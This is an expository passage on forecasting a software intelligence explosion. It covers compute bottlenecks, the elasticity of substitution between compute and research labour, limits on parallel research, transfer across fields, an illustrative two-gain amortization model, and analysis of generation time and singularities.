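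Sceptics of a software-driven intelligence explosion argue that automated AI research would soon run short of experiments. Automation would multiply the researchers but not the chips, so most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument in order to dispute it. According to the sceptics, better planning gets more out of each experiment, but only up to a limit. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so each advance needs more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

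### Getting more out of the same chips

Better researchers waste fewer experiments, as in the earlier example where ten well-designed tests replaced about 512. Savings in practice are smaller but still substantial. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with less than half the compute. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought mentions, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. This is weak evidence that talent matters a great deal even where everyone depends on experiments.

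Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If a run a thousandth of the full size gives the right answer, a laboratory can try a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-size test. But small runs mislead when the benefit of a method depends on scale, as it did for the Transformer. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a key crux of the debate. Forethought replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments close to the frontier were possible, yet algorithms kept improving. That reply is weaker if, as Gundlach and colleagues calculate, much of the measured improvement came from the growth of the training runs.

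Better software reduces the compute each run needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers. This gain disappears if useful experiments have to grow in size with the largest training runs. Forethought's fallback argument is that a laboratory needs only one good route to better AI. Some routes, such as better scaffolding, may need few large experiments, and a laboratory with abundant AI labour would choose those.

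### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of computing to labour by σ%. The usual formula combines experiment compute K and research labour L into a single amount of research effort F:

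F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but experiment compute does not, with γ at one half and effort starting at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
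| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour alone cannot raise output past a ceiling. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and labour can eventually produce nearly all the output by itself.

The row for 0.71 is close to an estimate for American manufacturing, which Epoch AI has used to argue that a software-only explosion would soon fizzle out. Forethought considers factories a poor guide. A washing-machine plant has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment, and the ratio of labour to capital in manufacturing studies often varies only about twofold, whereas forecasts of automated research involve increases of many orders of magnitude. Longer-run studies also tend to find higher values, perhaps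 because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware despite the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation to see when full automation leads to explosive growth. If σ is above 1, the old condition r > 1 still applies. If σ equals 1, labour provides only part of the effort, and the condition becomes

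(1 − γ) · r > 1

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that computing takes about two thirds of research spending, which would make γ about two thirds. Even in this middle case, every estimate of r would be divided by three, so central values of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to 0.4 to 0.6, too low for acceleration.

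These conditions assume that better software multiplies the researchers and leaves the number of experiments unchanged. Suppose instead that each doubling of software also doubles the number of useful experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any value of σ:

F(A · K, A · L) = A · F(K, L)

The condition is again r > 1 and no longer depends on σ. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related point that an elasticity describes how inputs combine at one moment and cannot show whether accumulated ideas will make the same chips more productive later. So σ matters most if experiments must scale with frontier models, because more efficient software then doesn't let a laboratory run more of the experiments it needs.

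### Two estimates from 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They collected yearly figures for staff, wages, chip rental prices and computing, 27 observations in all. If H is the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs should follow

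ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant

with a different constant for each company. The slope came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending. By this estimate, the two inputs are strong substitutes.

The alternative version counts full-size experiments instead of raw computing. If T is the computing used for training the company's models, the number of such experiments is

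E = x · K / T

where x is the benefit of extrapolation, equal to 1,000 if tests at a thousandth of the full size are good enough. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments rises with them.

The same records can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory's staff and wages stay constant while computing becomes ten times cheaper, and the laboratory responds by using 400 times as much for research. That is far more than a proportional response, and σ is ln 400 / ln 10, or about 2.6. But if the laboratory's largest training run has also grown 400-fold, a full-size experiment costs 40 times as much as before, and the laboratory still runs the same number per researcher.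 It did not replace any of these experiments with labour when they became more expensive, so σ appears to be zero.

The real data resemble this example too closely. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Their number of full-size experiments is therefore constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so the estimate of σ depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. If 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments, the company used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs. However, the two sources may define research differently.

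The first estimate is also uncertain. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of computing differently gives 0.89. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

More than a year later, nobody seems to have published a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. In October, Tadepalli cited the same paper on the possible bottleneck and left a full account of computing's role to future research. The September paper suggests giving teams random amounts of labour and computing, possibly with AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much faster their work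 would go with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well methods from small runs work in large ones, but only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Presumably the company expected the agents to be worth more than the experiments those chips could otherwise have run. This shift is a hint about σ but isn't enough to determine it, because the share may have started close to zero and the agents had also improved.

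### Predicting a result instead of measuring it

A laboratory could skip some experiments if it could predict how they would turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could make such predictions, using pairs of competing methods from conference papers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read descriptions of both methods, without results, and predicted which one won on most of the benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was newer than the model's training data.

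GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with a tool for searching older papers, and other leading models of the time did little better. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of methods, it scored 77%. An answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two methods swapped places, so independent random answers would score 25%, and the models without this training may have been better at predicting outcomes than their scores suggest. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

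Newer methods usually win in published papers, so the system could have scored well by favoring them, but its accuracy was about the same when the older method had won. A better test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which took researchers an average of 103 hours per idea. The system got 63.6% of these comparisons right. With so few cases, random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

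Such predictions are useful even though they are often wrong. If a laboratory can afford to test only one method from each pair, a system with 77% accuracy will usually choose the better one. But it replaces only part of the experiment. When both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, running the comparison provides one bit of information, while a prediction that is right 77% of the time provides

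1 − H(0.77) ≈ 0.22 bits

The system learned this skill mostly from experiments that other people had already run. Training on known outcomes produced the large gain. Training on the model's own written reasoning, selected for reaching the right answers, left it at 48%, so it doesn't seem to have been able to work out the results by reasoning more. The much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 45% to 54% when trained on the same outcomes. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from better reasoning and from knowledge of more recent research, which also came from experiments.

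Prediction of this kind is therefore largely amortized: it uses the results of thousands of past experiments to give quick answers about new ones. Extrapolation from small training runs works similarly, by fitting a curve to old results. Both are least reliable for methods unlike the earlier ones, which may be the methods most worth finding. A laboratory that relied on its predictor would still have to run new experiments to keep the predictor up to date.

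Predicting which research ideas will succeed could save experiments without requiring a large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past leaderboard results predict outcomes at least as well as frontier models. The work covers only language processing, and it does not measure how much a research team would gain by using the predictions to choose projects.

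### How much research can happen at once

Even with unlimited chips, a laboratory could not finish all its research immediately. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two identical factories can make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one result. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

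The standard growth equation allows for some of this through λ, but it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell argues that there is a ceiling at any given time, which depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work together usefully. Anthropic's teams of coordinated agents are an example.

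Part of the ceiling comes from the order in which experiments have to happen. A laboratory with enough chips could test all 1,024 methods at the same time and have its answer after one run. Now suppose it faces ten such choices, and the best option at each stage depends on all the earlier ones. Working in order takes ten rounds and about 10,000 runs. To finish in a single round, it would have to test every combination, about 10^30 runs. If a run takes a week, the research takes ten weeks, however many researchers there are. Faster chips or shorter experiments would help, but more copies of the same chips would not. (Waiting for experiments also lengthens the generation time.)

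The rest comes from coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They would have an advantage over people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs instantly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But identical copies share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make their AI researchers more varied than any human team.

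The effect on takeoff depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the standard forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than AI software, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If it only sustains ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without causing it to keep accelerating. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than this ceiling, so historical data provide little evidence of where the ceiling lies. Nobody has yet measured it for AI research, but one proposed test would give ever larger groups of agents the same fixed time to speed up nanoGPT training and record when extra agents stop helping.

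### Whether gains in AI research carry over to other fields

AI research gets unusually quick feedback. Karpathy's agent could test hundreds of changes in two days because its whole experiment, from the model to the score, ran on a chip it controlled. A drug trial can take years, and a negotiation or a battle happens once. Benjamin Jones writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

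In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed starts from the observation that models are good at what they have practised. Developers often improve them by building one training environment at a time to fix a particular weakness, which would be a strange use of effort if skills transferred easily from one task to another.

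For most work outside programming, the material for practice does not exist, and a more efficient learning algorithm does not help without relevant examples. Published code is the programmer's finished work, but a biography of a president only describes the job. Training on the biography is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed notes that language models can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion and still play it badly.

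Reed does not expect simulations to fill the gap either. An AI researcher in a data centre cannot check whether a simulated negotiation resembles a real one without observing real ones. Even programming benchmarks can mislead. On one well-known test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed also argues, more speculatively, that customers reveal what they want only when someone offers it to them, so part of the information a business needs does not exist until the business enters the market. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument. In the terms used here, Reed claims that other fields need their own discovery gains, which AI companies can get only by deploying their systems in those fields or by running such businesses themselves.

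The argument is weakest where derivation is enough, as in much of mathematics and software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise suggests that acceleration could extend to many tasks whose results are easy to verify, and perhaps later to others. It separates the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad ability that matters to the rest of the economy. Let s be the percentage by which broad ability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. Then

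growth of broad ability = s × growth of software efficiency

If the growth rate of efficiency doubles each year while s halves, broad ability grows at a constant rate, even though AI research speeds up greatly.

Some evidence suggests that s has been stable. Over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in training compute has raised the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by roughly the same amount. But the index consists of the kind of tests that Reed distrusts, and the trend is for compute, which may not have the same effect as better algorithms. Developers also kept adding new data as their models grew, including material from paid experts. An isolated laboratory would not have that supply.

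Another argument for transfer comes from pretraining on varied text, which gave language models abilities that nobody had trained separately. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that reinforcement learning on many tasks may do the same. Reed replied that more than a year of heavy investment had produced no convincing evidence of such broad transfer.

The most serious objection to Reed's view is that an automated laboratory would not need to master every profession in advance if it could build a system that learns new ones quickly on the job, an ability called continual learning. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a realistic range of problems to test it on. That may be too pessimistic, because a laboratory could hold back whole categories of existing tasks from training and then measure how fast a system learns them. However, success on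 those tasks might not carry over to a hospital or a factory.

Even if Reed is right that AI systems must practise in the real world, some kinds of practice might not take long. A thousand copies of a system could collect 10,000 examples of a customer complaint in a day by handling ten each and sharing what they learn. But they would still have to wait five years to learn whether a treatment prevents a disease over that time.

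## A takeoff model with two kinds of gain

The standard growth equation describes all software progress with a single quantity, A. A small model with two quantities can show what changes when some gains come from training a system on what it can already find and others need new information. This illustrative model was built for this reference and is not a published forecast. Its parameter values are round numbers, not estimates.

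Let x be the natural logarithm of the software level that a laboratory has realised, so that adding 0.69 to x means doubling the software. Let q be the logarithm of the discovered stock, meaning everything the laboratory has learned from experiments and other outside information. The level it could reach by training in everything its present system can find by search is

y = q + ρx

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how far a better system extends its own search. If ρ is 0, search reaches the same level however good the system becomes. If ρ is 0.5, a tenfold better system can reach a level about 3.2 times higher, which is the square root of ten. The amortization gap is y − x, and the laboratory closes it at a speed a:

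dx/dt = a(y − x)

Closing the original gap produces only amortization gains. When ρ is above zero, later gains also include derivation, because the improved system finds answers that the original lacked the resources to search for.

### A fixed stock of discoveries

Suppose the laboratory stops making discoveries, so that q stays fixed. If x starts at 0, the initial gap is q. Closing it improves the system, which extends the search and opens a new gap. This continues until x catches up with y, and setting the two equal gives the total gain:

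x = q / (1 − ρ)

With a tenfold initial gap and ρ = 0.5, the first round of training multiplies the software level by 10, the second by 3.2 and the third by 1.8. All the rounds together multiply it by 100. At ρ = 1, each round opens a gap as large as the one it closed, so the software level has no ceiling. The table shows how the software level grows from a tenfold gap when a is 1 per year.

| ρ | Gain after one year | Total gain |
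|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 6.1× | 100× |
| 0.8 | 8.1× | 100,000× |
| 0.9 | 8.9× | 10 billion× |
| 1 | 10× | No ceiling |

After a year, it would be hard to tell a laboratory with ρ = 0.5 from one with ρ = 0.8, although the second will end up a thousand times further ahead. Fast early progress from self-training is therefore weak evidence of where that progress will stop. AlphaGo Zero behaved like a system with a high ρ but eventually reached a plateau, which is a reason to doubt that ρ can stay near 1 indefinitely.

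Nearly the same equations describe some real training runs. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on their own selected answers. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, judged them, and trained on the one it was most confident in, out of those it had judged good enough. They tracked the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers and about its selected ones. In their equations, both uncertainties fall at rates proportional to the gap between them, and uncertainty about ordinary answers falls faster. The ratio of the slower rate to the faster one corresponds to ρ. The total improvement is the part of the initial gap that eventually closes, divided by one minus this ratio.

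Over ten passes through the training problems, the equations explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on a set of harder mathematics problems and from 73% to 89% on school problems. But many processes that gradually slow down would produce a similar curve, so the result is only weak evidence for the exact equations. Two other models eventually became less accurate on the harder problems as their confidence grew. Pass@k also fell slightly at large k, as it did in some of the reinforcement learning experiments.

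Sun and colleagues then added answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, which is like raising q. On the harder problems, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 49.2% to 53.5% when all the outside answers arrived at the start, and to 51.3% when they arrived in the eighth pass. The extra answers did not help on the school problems, where Llama was already almost as accurate as DeepSeek-V3. The timing made little difference to the other results either. Similarly, the final level in the two-gain model depends on how much the laboratory discovers and not on when.

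### A steady flow of discoveries

Now suppose that the discovered stock grows at a constant rate d. The realised level at first lags behind, but the gap widens until amortization keeps pace. From then on, x grows at

d / (1 − ρ)

whatever the value of a. If discoveries alone would make software 1.5 times better each year and ρ is 0.5, software becomes 1.5², or 2.25, times better each year.

The speed of amortization determines only how far the laboratory lags behind what it could reach. In this example, the lag is a factor of 2.25 with a = 1 per year and 1.22 with a = 4. A laboratory that raises a from 1 to 4 gains a factor of about 3.4 in software, after which growth returns to 2.25 times a year. Someone who measured progress during the transition could easily mistake the temporary speedup for a lasting one.

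### When better software speeds up discovery

The rate of discovery is unlikely to stay constant once AI systems do the research. In the standard equation, A both supplies the research labour and makes further ideas harder to find. In the two-gain model, realised software supplies the labour, while the discovered stock determines how hard the next discovery is:

dq/dt = δ · e^(λx − βq)

The constant δ now includes the laboratory's fixed computing power. If amortization is fast, x stays close to q/(1 − ρ), and the equation becomes approximately

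dq/dt = δ · e^((λ/(1 − ρ) − β)q)

Growth accelerates when the exponent is positive, which requires

λ / (1 − ρ) > β

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the old condition, λ > β. A higher ρ makes acceleration easier because each discovery leads to further gains through search and training, and the improved system then does more research. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, progress fades under the standard equation but accelerates in the two-gain model if ρ is above 0.25.

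This assumes that researchers need nothing except computing power to run on. If they also need experiments and the supply of experiment compute is fixed, research effort depends on labour only through its share, α. In the middle case discussed earlier, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, the condition becomes

αλ / (1 − ρ) > β

ρ now has to exceed 0.625 if labour's share is one half, or 0.75 if it is one third. These higher thresholds do not apply if better software also multiplies the number of useful experiments.

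A laboratory could therefore have an intelligence explosion even if λ is smaller than β, as long as its AI systems can keep turning each discovery into a long series of further gains. Even a huge amortization gap would not guarantee an explosion, because the condition does not include the size of the gap.

### Correcting r for an old gap

Forecasters estimate r from the past by dividing the growth of software by the growth of research input, which works if software has been growing at a constant rate. If software improves threefold a year while research input doubles,

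r = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58

Now suppose that 40% of the growth in log software came from drawing down an old amortization gap, and that this would have happened without growing research input. Only the other 60% can continue once the gap has closed, so the corrected value is

r = 0.6 × 1.58 ≈ 0.95

The forecast changes from acceleration to fading progress. But no correction is due if discovery keeps refilling the gap. In that case, software grows 1/(1 − ρ) times as fast as the discovered stock, and the measured ratio is

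r = (λ/β) / (1 − ρ)

Growth accelerates only if this quantity exceeds 1. Amortization may account for much of past progress and still be a lasting part of the process.

A forecaster needs to know whether the gap has been shrinking to decide whether a correction is needed. With ρ = 0.5, a 40% correction implies that the gap shrank by about a fifth each year, for example from tenfold to eightfold. In the model, software growth equals a times the log of the gap, so a shrinking gap would also slow growth unless the laboratory put more effort into amortization. Steady growth in the past is therefore some evidence of a steady gap, but only if a was constant. The gap may also have widened, for instance when developers found ways to make long reasoning more productive, in which case estimates of r would be too low.

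*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by a factor of 2.3. With computing weighted at two thirds, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software, which improved threefold. These figures imply an r of about 0.96 even before any correction, and the 40% correction would reduce it to 0.57. But the figures leave out researchers at universities and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. If research input outside the company grew more slowly, the true r is higher.

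A similar dispute concerns human data. Developers have improved their training data partly by extracting knowledge from experts, but this will help much less in training systems that are better than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that losing this source would cause a one-time slowdown without changing whether progress accelerates. If each later step would have been shorter than the last, that remains true when they all take 50% longer.

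That argument is right if human data made each unit of research more productive by a constant factor, because that factor belongs in δ, which does not affect the estimate of r. If the data instead added growth that did not depend on research effort, the estimate of r is too high and the correction applies. Forethought considers a third possibility, that good data becomes harder to obtain as its quality approaches that of the best human work. Past growth rates would then include this slowdown. Once AI systems had passed the human level, the slowdown would end, and r would be higher than the estimate from past data.

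Forethought does accept a correction for computing power. If software progress would have been half as fast without ever-larger training runs, r is half the estimate from past data, which in the example above means 0.79 instead of 1.58. The case for this correction is stronger than for the amortization one, because an explosion on fixed hardware would by definition happen without growth in computing power, whereas the amortization gap might keep reopening.

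### A bounded burst

Even if progress eventually fades, closing a large gap could make it very fast for a while. Suppose a laboratory has a 30-fold gap and ρ = 0, and closes the gap so quickly that it makes few discoveries in the meantime. Its research labour rises 30-fold. With λ = 0.5, discovery at first speeds up by a factor of

30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

If labour's share of research effort is one half because experiment compute is fixed, the factor is only 30^0.25, or about 2.3. Forethought uses similar arithmetic to estimate that ten times the labour would make software progress about three times as fast if labour's share is about one half.

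How long the burst lasts depends on how quickly discoveries become harder. Suppose β is 1 and the discovered stock was on course to double in a year. Without a limit on experiments, the next doubling takes less than three months. Further doublings take longer, and discovery returns to its original speed after about 2.4 years, when the stock has grown another 30-fold. Combined with the original amortization gain, this makes software 900 times better than before. If labour's share is one half, discovery returns to its original speed after 1.1 years, when the stock has only tripled.

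Such a burst could look like the start of an explosion during the first few months, but each later doubling takes longer than the one before. An observer who counted the amortization gain as part of the same trend might take some time to notice the slowdown, because the realised level would already have risen 30-fold.

### Learning and invention in the economy

The economist Alwyn Young built a similar model of factories in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (1993). It combines deliberate invention with the skill that workers gain through practice. In many earlier models, practice could improve productivity forever. Young objected that, over long periods of history, people practiced a great deal and made very little progress. For thousands of years, for example, Europeans used a harness that choked their horses, until invaders brought a better one in the sixth century.

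In Young's model, N is the most advanced product invented so far, and T is the most advanced one that workers have fully learned to make. T can approach N but never pass it, much as amortization cannot exceed what search can reach. New products are also harder to make at first than mature ones. After James Watt invented the separate condenser in 1765, the steam engine was still mainly a pump for mines. In 1869, water still provided 48% of the primary power in American manufacturing.

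When the economy grows steadily, T and N advance at the same rate and the distance between them is constant. The two-gain model behaves in the same way when discoveries arrive steadily. If the market is too small to repay the cost of inventing, nobody invents, and growth stops however quickly workers learn. If inventing is very cheap, companies patent products long before anyone can make them profitably. Half of the manufacturing workers then make products that they can still learn to make better, and the economy grows at the rate

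g = ψL / (2 + ψc)

where L is the number of workers, ψ (psi) is the speed at which each one learns, and c is the labour needed for an invention. A subsidy for invention would lengthen the queue of unused patents without raising the growth rate.

The speed of learning therefore determines growth in this last case, whereas a had no effect on long-run growth in the two-gain model with a fixed rate of discovery. But a does matter once better software speeds up discovery. When growth accelerates, discoveries arrive faster than the laboratory can train their consequences into its systems. Discovery can't run ahead forever, though, because new ideas keep getting harder to find and only the realised software supplies more labour. Over time, q settles near (λ/β)x, and the equation for amortization becomes

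dx/dt ≈ a(λ/β + ρ − 1) · x

With λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the coefficient of x is a/4. If a is 1 per year, the growth rate of software eventually doubles every 2.8 years. If a is 4, it doubles about every eight months. Like Young's economy with cheap invention, this laboratory has more new ideas than it can absorb, and faster amortization would permanently speed up its growth.

### Generation time

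Because x is a logarithm, software in this last case grows as the exponential of an exponential, but its level remains finite at every date. Under the standard equation with r above 1, the software level instead becomes infinite at a particular date, which is called a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines when models of this kind have singularities.

Start with a model in which software improves continuously, at a speed f(A) that depends on its level. The time it takes to get from the present level to infinity is

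∫ dA / f(A)

If f(A) is A², the integral is finite, so there is a singularity. If f(A) is A, the integral is infinite and growth is exponential. Some functions between these, such as A · ln A, produce faster-than-exponential growth but no singularity. The accelerating version of the two-gain model has the form A · ln A, since x is ln A.

Ord argues that this middle ground is much larger than the standard equation suggests, because real improvements arrive in steps rather than continuously. Let T_n be the generation time of the nth trip around the loop, and let ΔA_n be the improvement it brings. Ord's singularity theorem states that software reaches infinity at a finite time if and only if

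ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

Ord's Zeno condition requires infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time, and the boundlessness condition requires the sum of the improvements to exceed any limit.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many trips take about 100 years, and a singularity occurs at the end of that time even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

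Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time it takes software to become twice as good. If each trip takes three months and the first four multiply software by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days, and software improves 32,768-fold in a year. But as long as each trip takes three months, there can be no singularity. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, the infinite series of improvements could end in the eighth month only because the time between them shrank towards zero.

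Ord describes a possible route to a singularity that Ray Solomonoff modeled in 1985, when computers were regularly doubling in speed. In the model, AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the model reaches a singularity. In practice, building new chips requires materials, factories and tests that do not speed up in step with the researchers.

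Most people who use such models do not expect any quantity to become infinite. Ord treats a singularity in an equation as a sign that something the equation leaves out will probably take over before that date. If there is a minimum generation time and each trip improves software by the same percentage, progress would go through four phases:

0. People do the research, and software grows exponentially.
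1. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum, and software grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
3. Software approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ones, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Even without a singularity, the process could still be fast or dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never increased again, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

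However, a long generation time would not by itself prevent acceleration. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) assumes that training runs initially take about three months. In its central estimate without retraining, software has to double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. With retraining, the laboratory can use one more doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

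This calculation assumes that the laboratory starts shortening its training runs before AI fully automates research. In a second model, full automation arrives suddenly, when training runs still take 100 days. Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, for example 16 months instead of 5. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long. Forethought notes that improvements to prompts, tools and running efficiency need no retraining and could avoid much of the delay. Its models still reach infinity because the training time can shrink without limit, while Ord expects it to reach a minimum.

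### Why fast loops may run out early

Some loops are already very short. An agent can rewrite its scaffolding (the programs around the model) in seconds or minutes. A new pretraining method takes months to show results, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. If the fastest loop could continue without the slower ones, the long training runs would hardly matter.

Ord thinks such loops would soon saturate because each one improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffolding, for example, uses the same weights every time. The two-gain model represents this as a loop with a large a but a small initial gap and a low ρ. Suppose better scaffolding could at first double the software level, and ρ is 0.2. The total gain is then a factor of 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, even if each round takes only a second. To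 go further, the laboratory needs a discovery or a slower loop that changes the model itself.

The fastest loop may therefore be a poor measure of the generation time that matters for takeoff. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report the times for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Under the two-gain model, it would also help to know how much each loop still adds after several rounds, because a short loop with shrinking gains may be close to its limit.

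Growth rates alone would not show whether AI progress will lead to a singularity. A measure of AI ability that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on would grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions, because a singularity depends on how the process behaves at all higher levels. High returns today are still some evidence that progress will accelerate.

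### More researchers or better ones

When A measures efficiency, the standard equation describes a growing number of AI researchers with unchanged abilities. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and points out that it doesn't model Good's original idea of ever more intelligent machines. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the example that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

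Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also make its systems more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence. But the effect on r is hard to predict. It could rise, because more intelligent researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, or fall, because intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency for the same research input.

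There is also no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord compares two measures of the same system, the average time between its mistakes and the share of tasks it gets right. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, the first measure goes to infinity while the second reaches 100%. A singularity in the first measure would therefore mean only that the system had mastered those tasks. A singularity in efficiency might be similarly limited, because even unlimited computing power might not help with tasks whose results nobody can check.

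The two-gain model has the same problem, because x combines gains from using less computation per answer with gains from better answers. The model is most informative for tasks where search and a reliable verifier can turn extra computation into better results, so that efficiency and ability are closely connected. The connection is weaker for judging a research proposal or writing an essay, and ρ is probably lower.

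### The weakest assumptions

The model's results depend heavily on the value of ρ and on the assumption that it is constant. Raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total gain from a tenfold gap by a factor of 100,000, and no forecaster could measure ρ that precisely from a few rounds of training. ρ also probably falls as a system improves, because networks have a limited size and some long chains of reasoning are hard to train into them. The formula would then greatly overestimate the total gain.

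The speed of amortization is unlikely to be constant either. Sun and colleagues defend fixed coefficients only as a local approximation. In their own results for a model with a billion weights, the coefficient for how fast ordinary answers improve was 146 with little training after pretraining, and 16 after the full process, including reinforcement learning. New techniques could slow amortization further. Forethought points out that today's models learned about the Transformer from an enormous amount of human writing and code. Nothing comparable will exist for a method an AI system has just invented, so the laboratory will have to produce its own examples before later models can use the method well.

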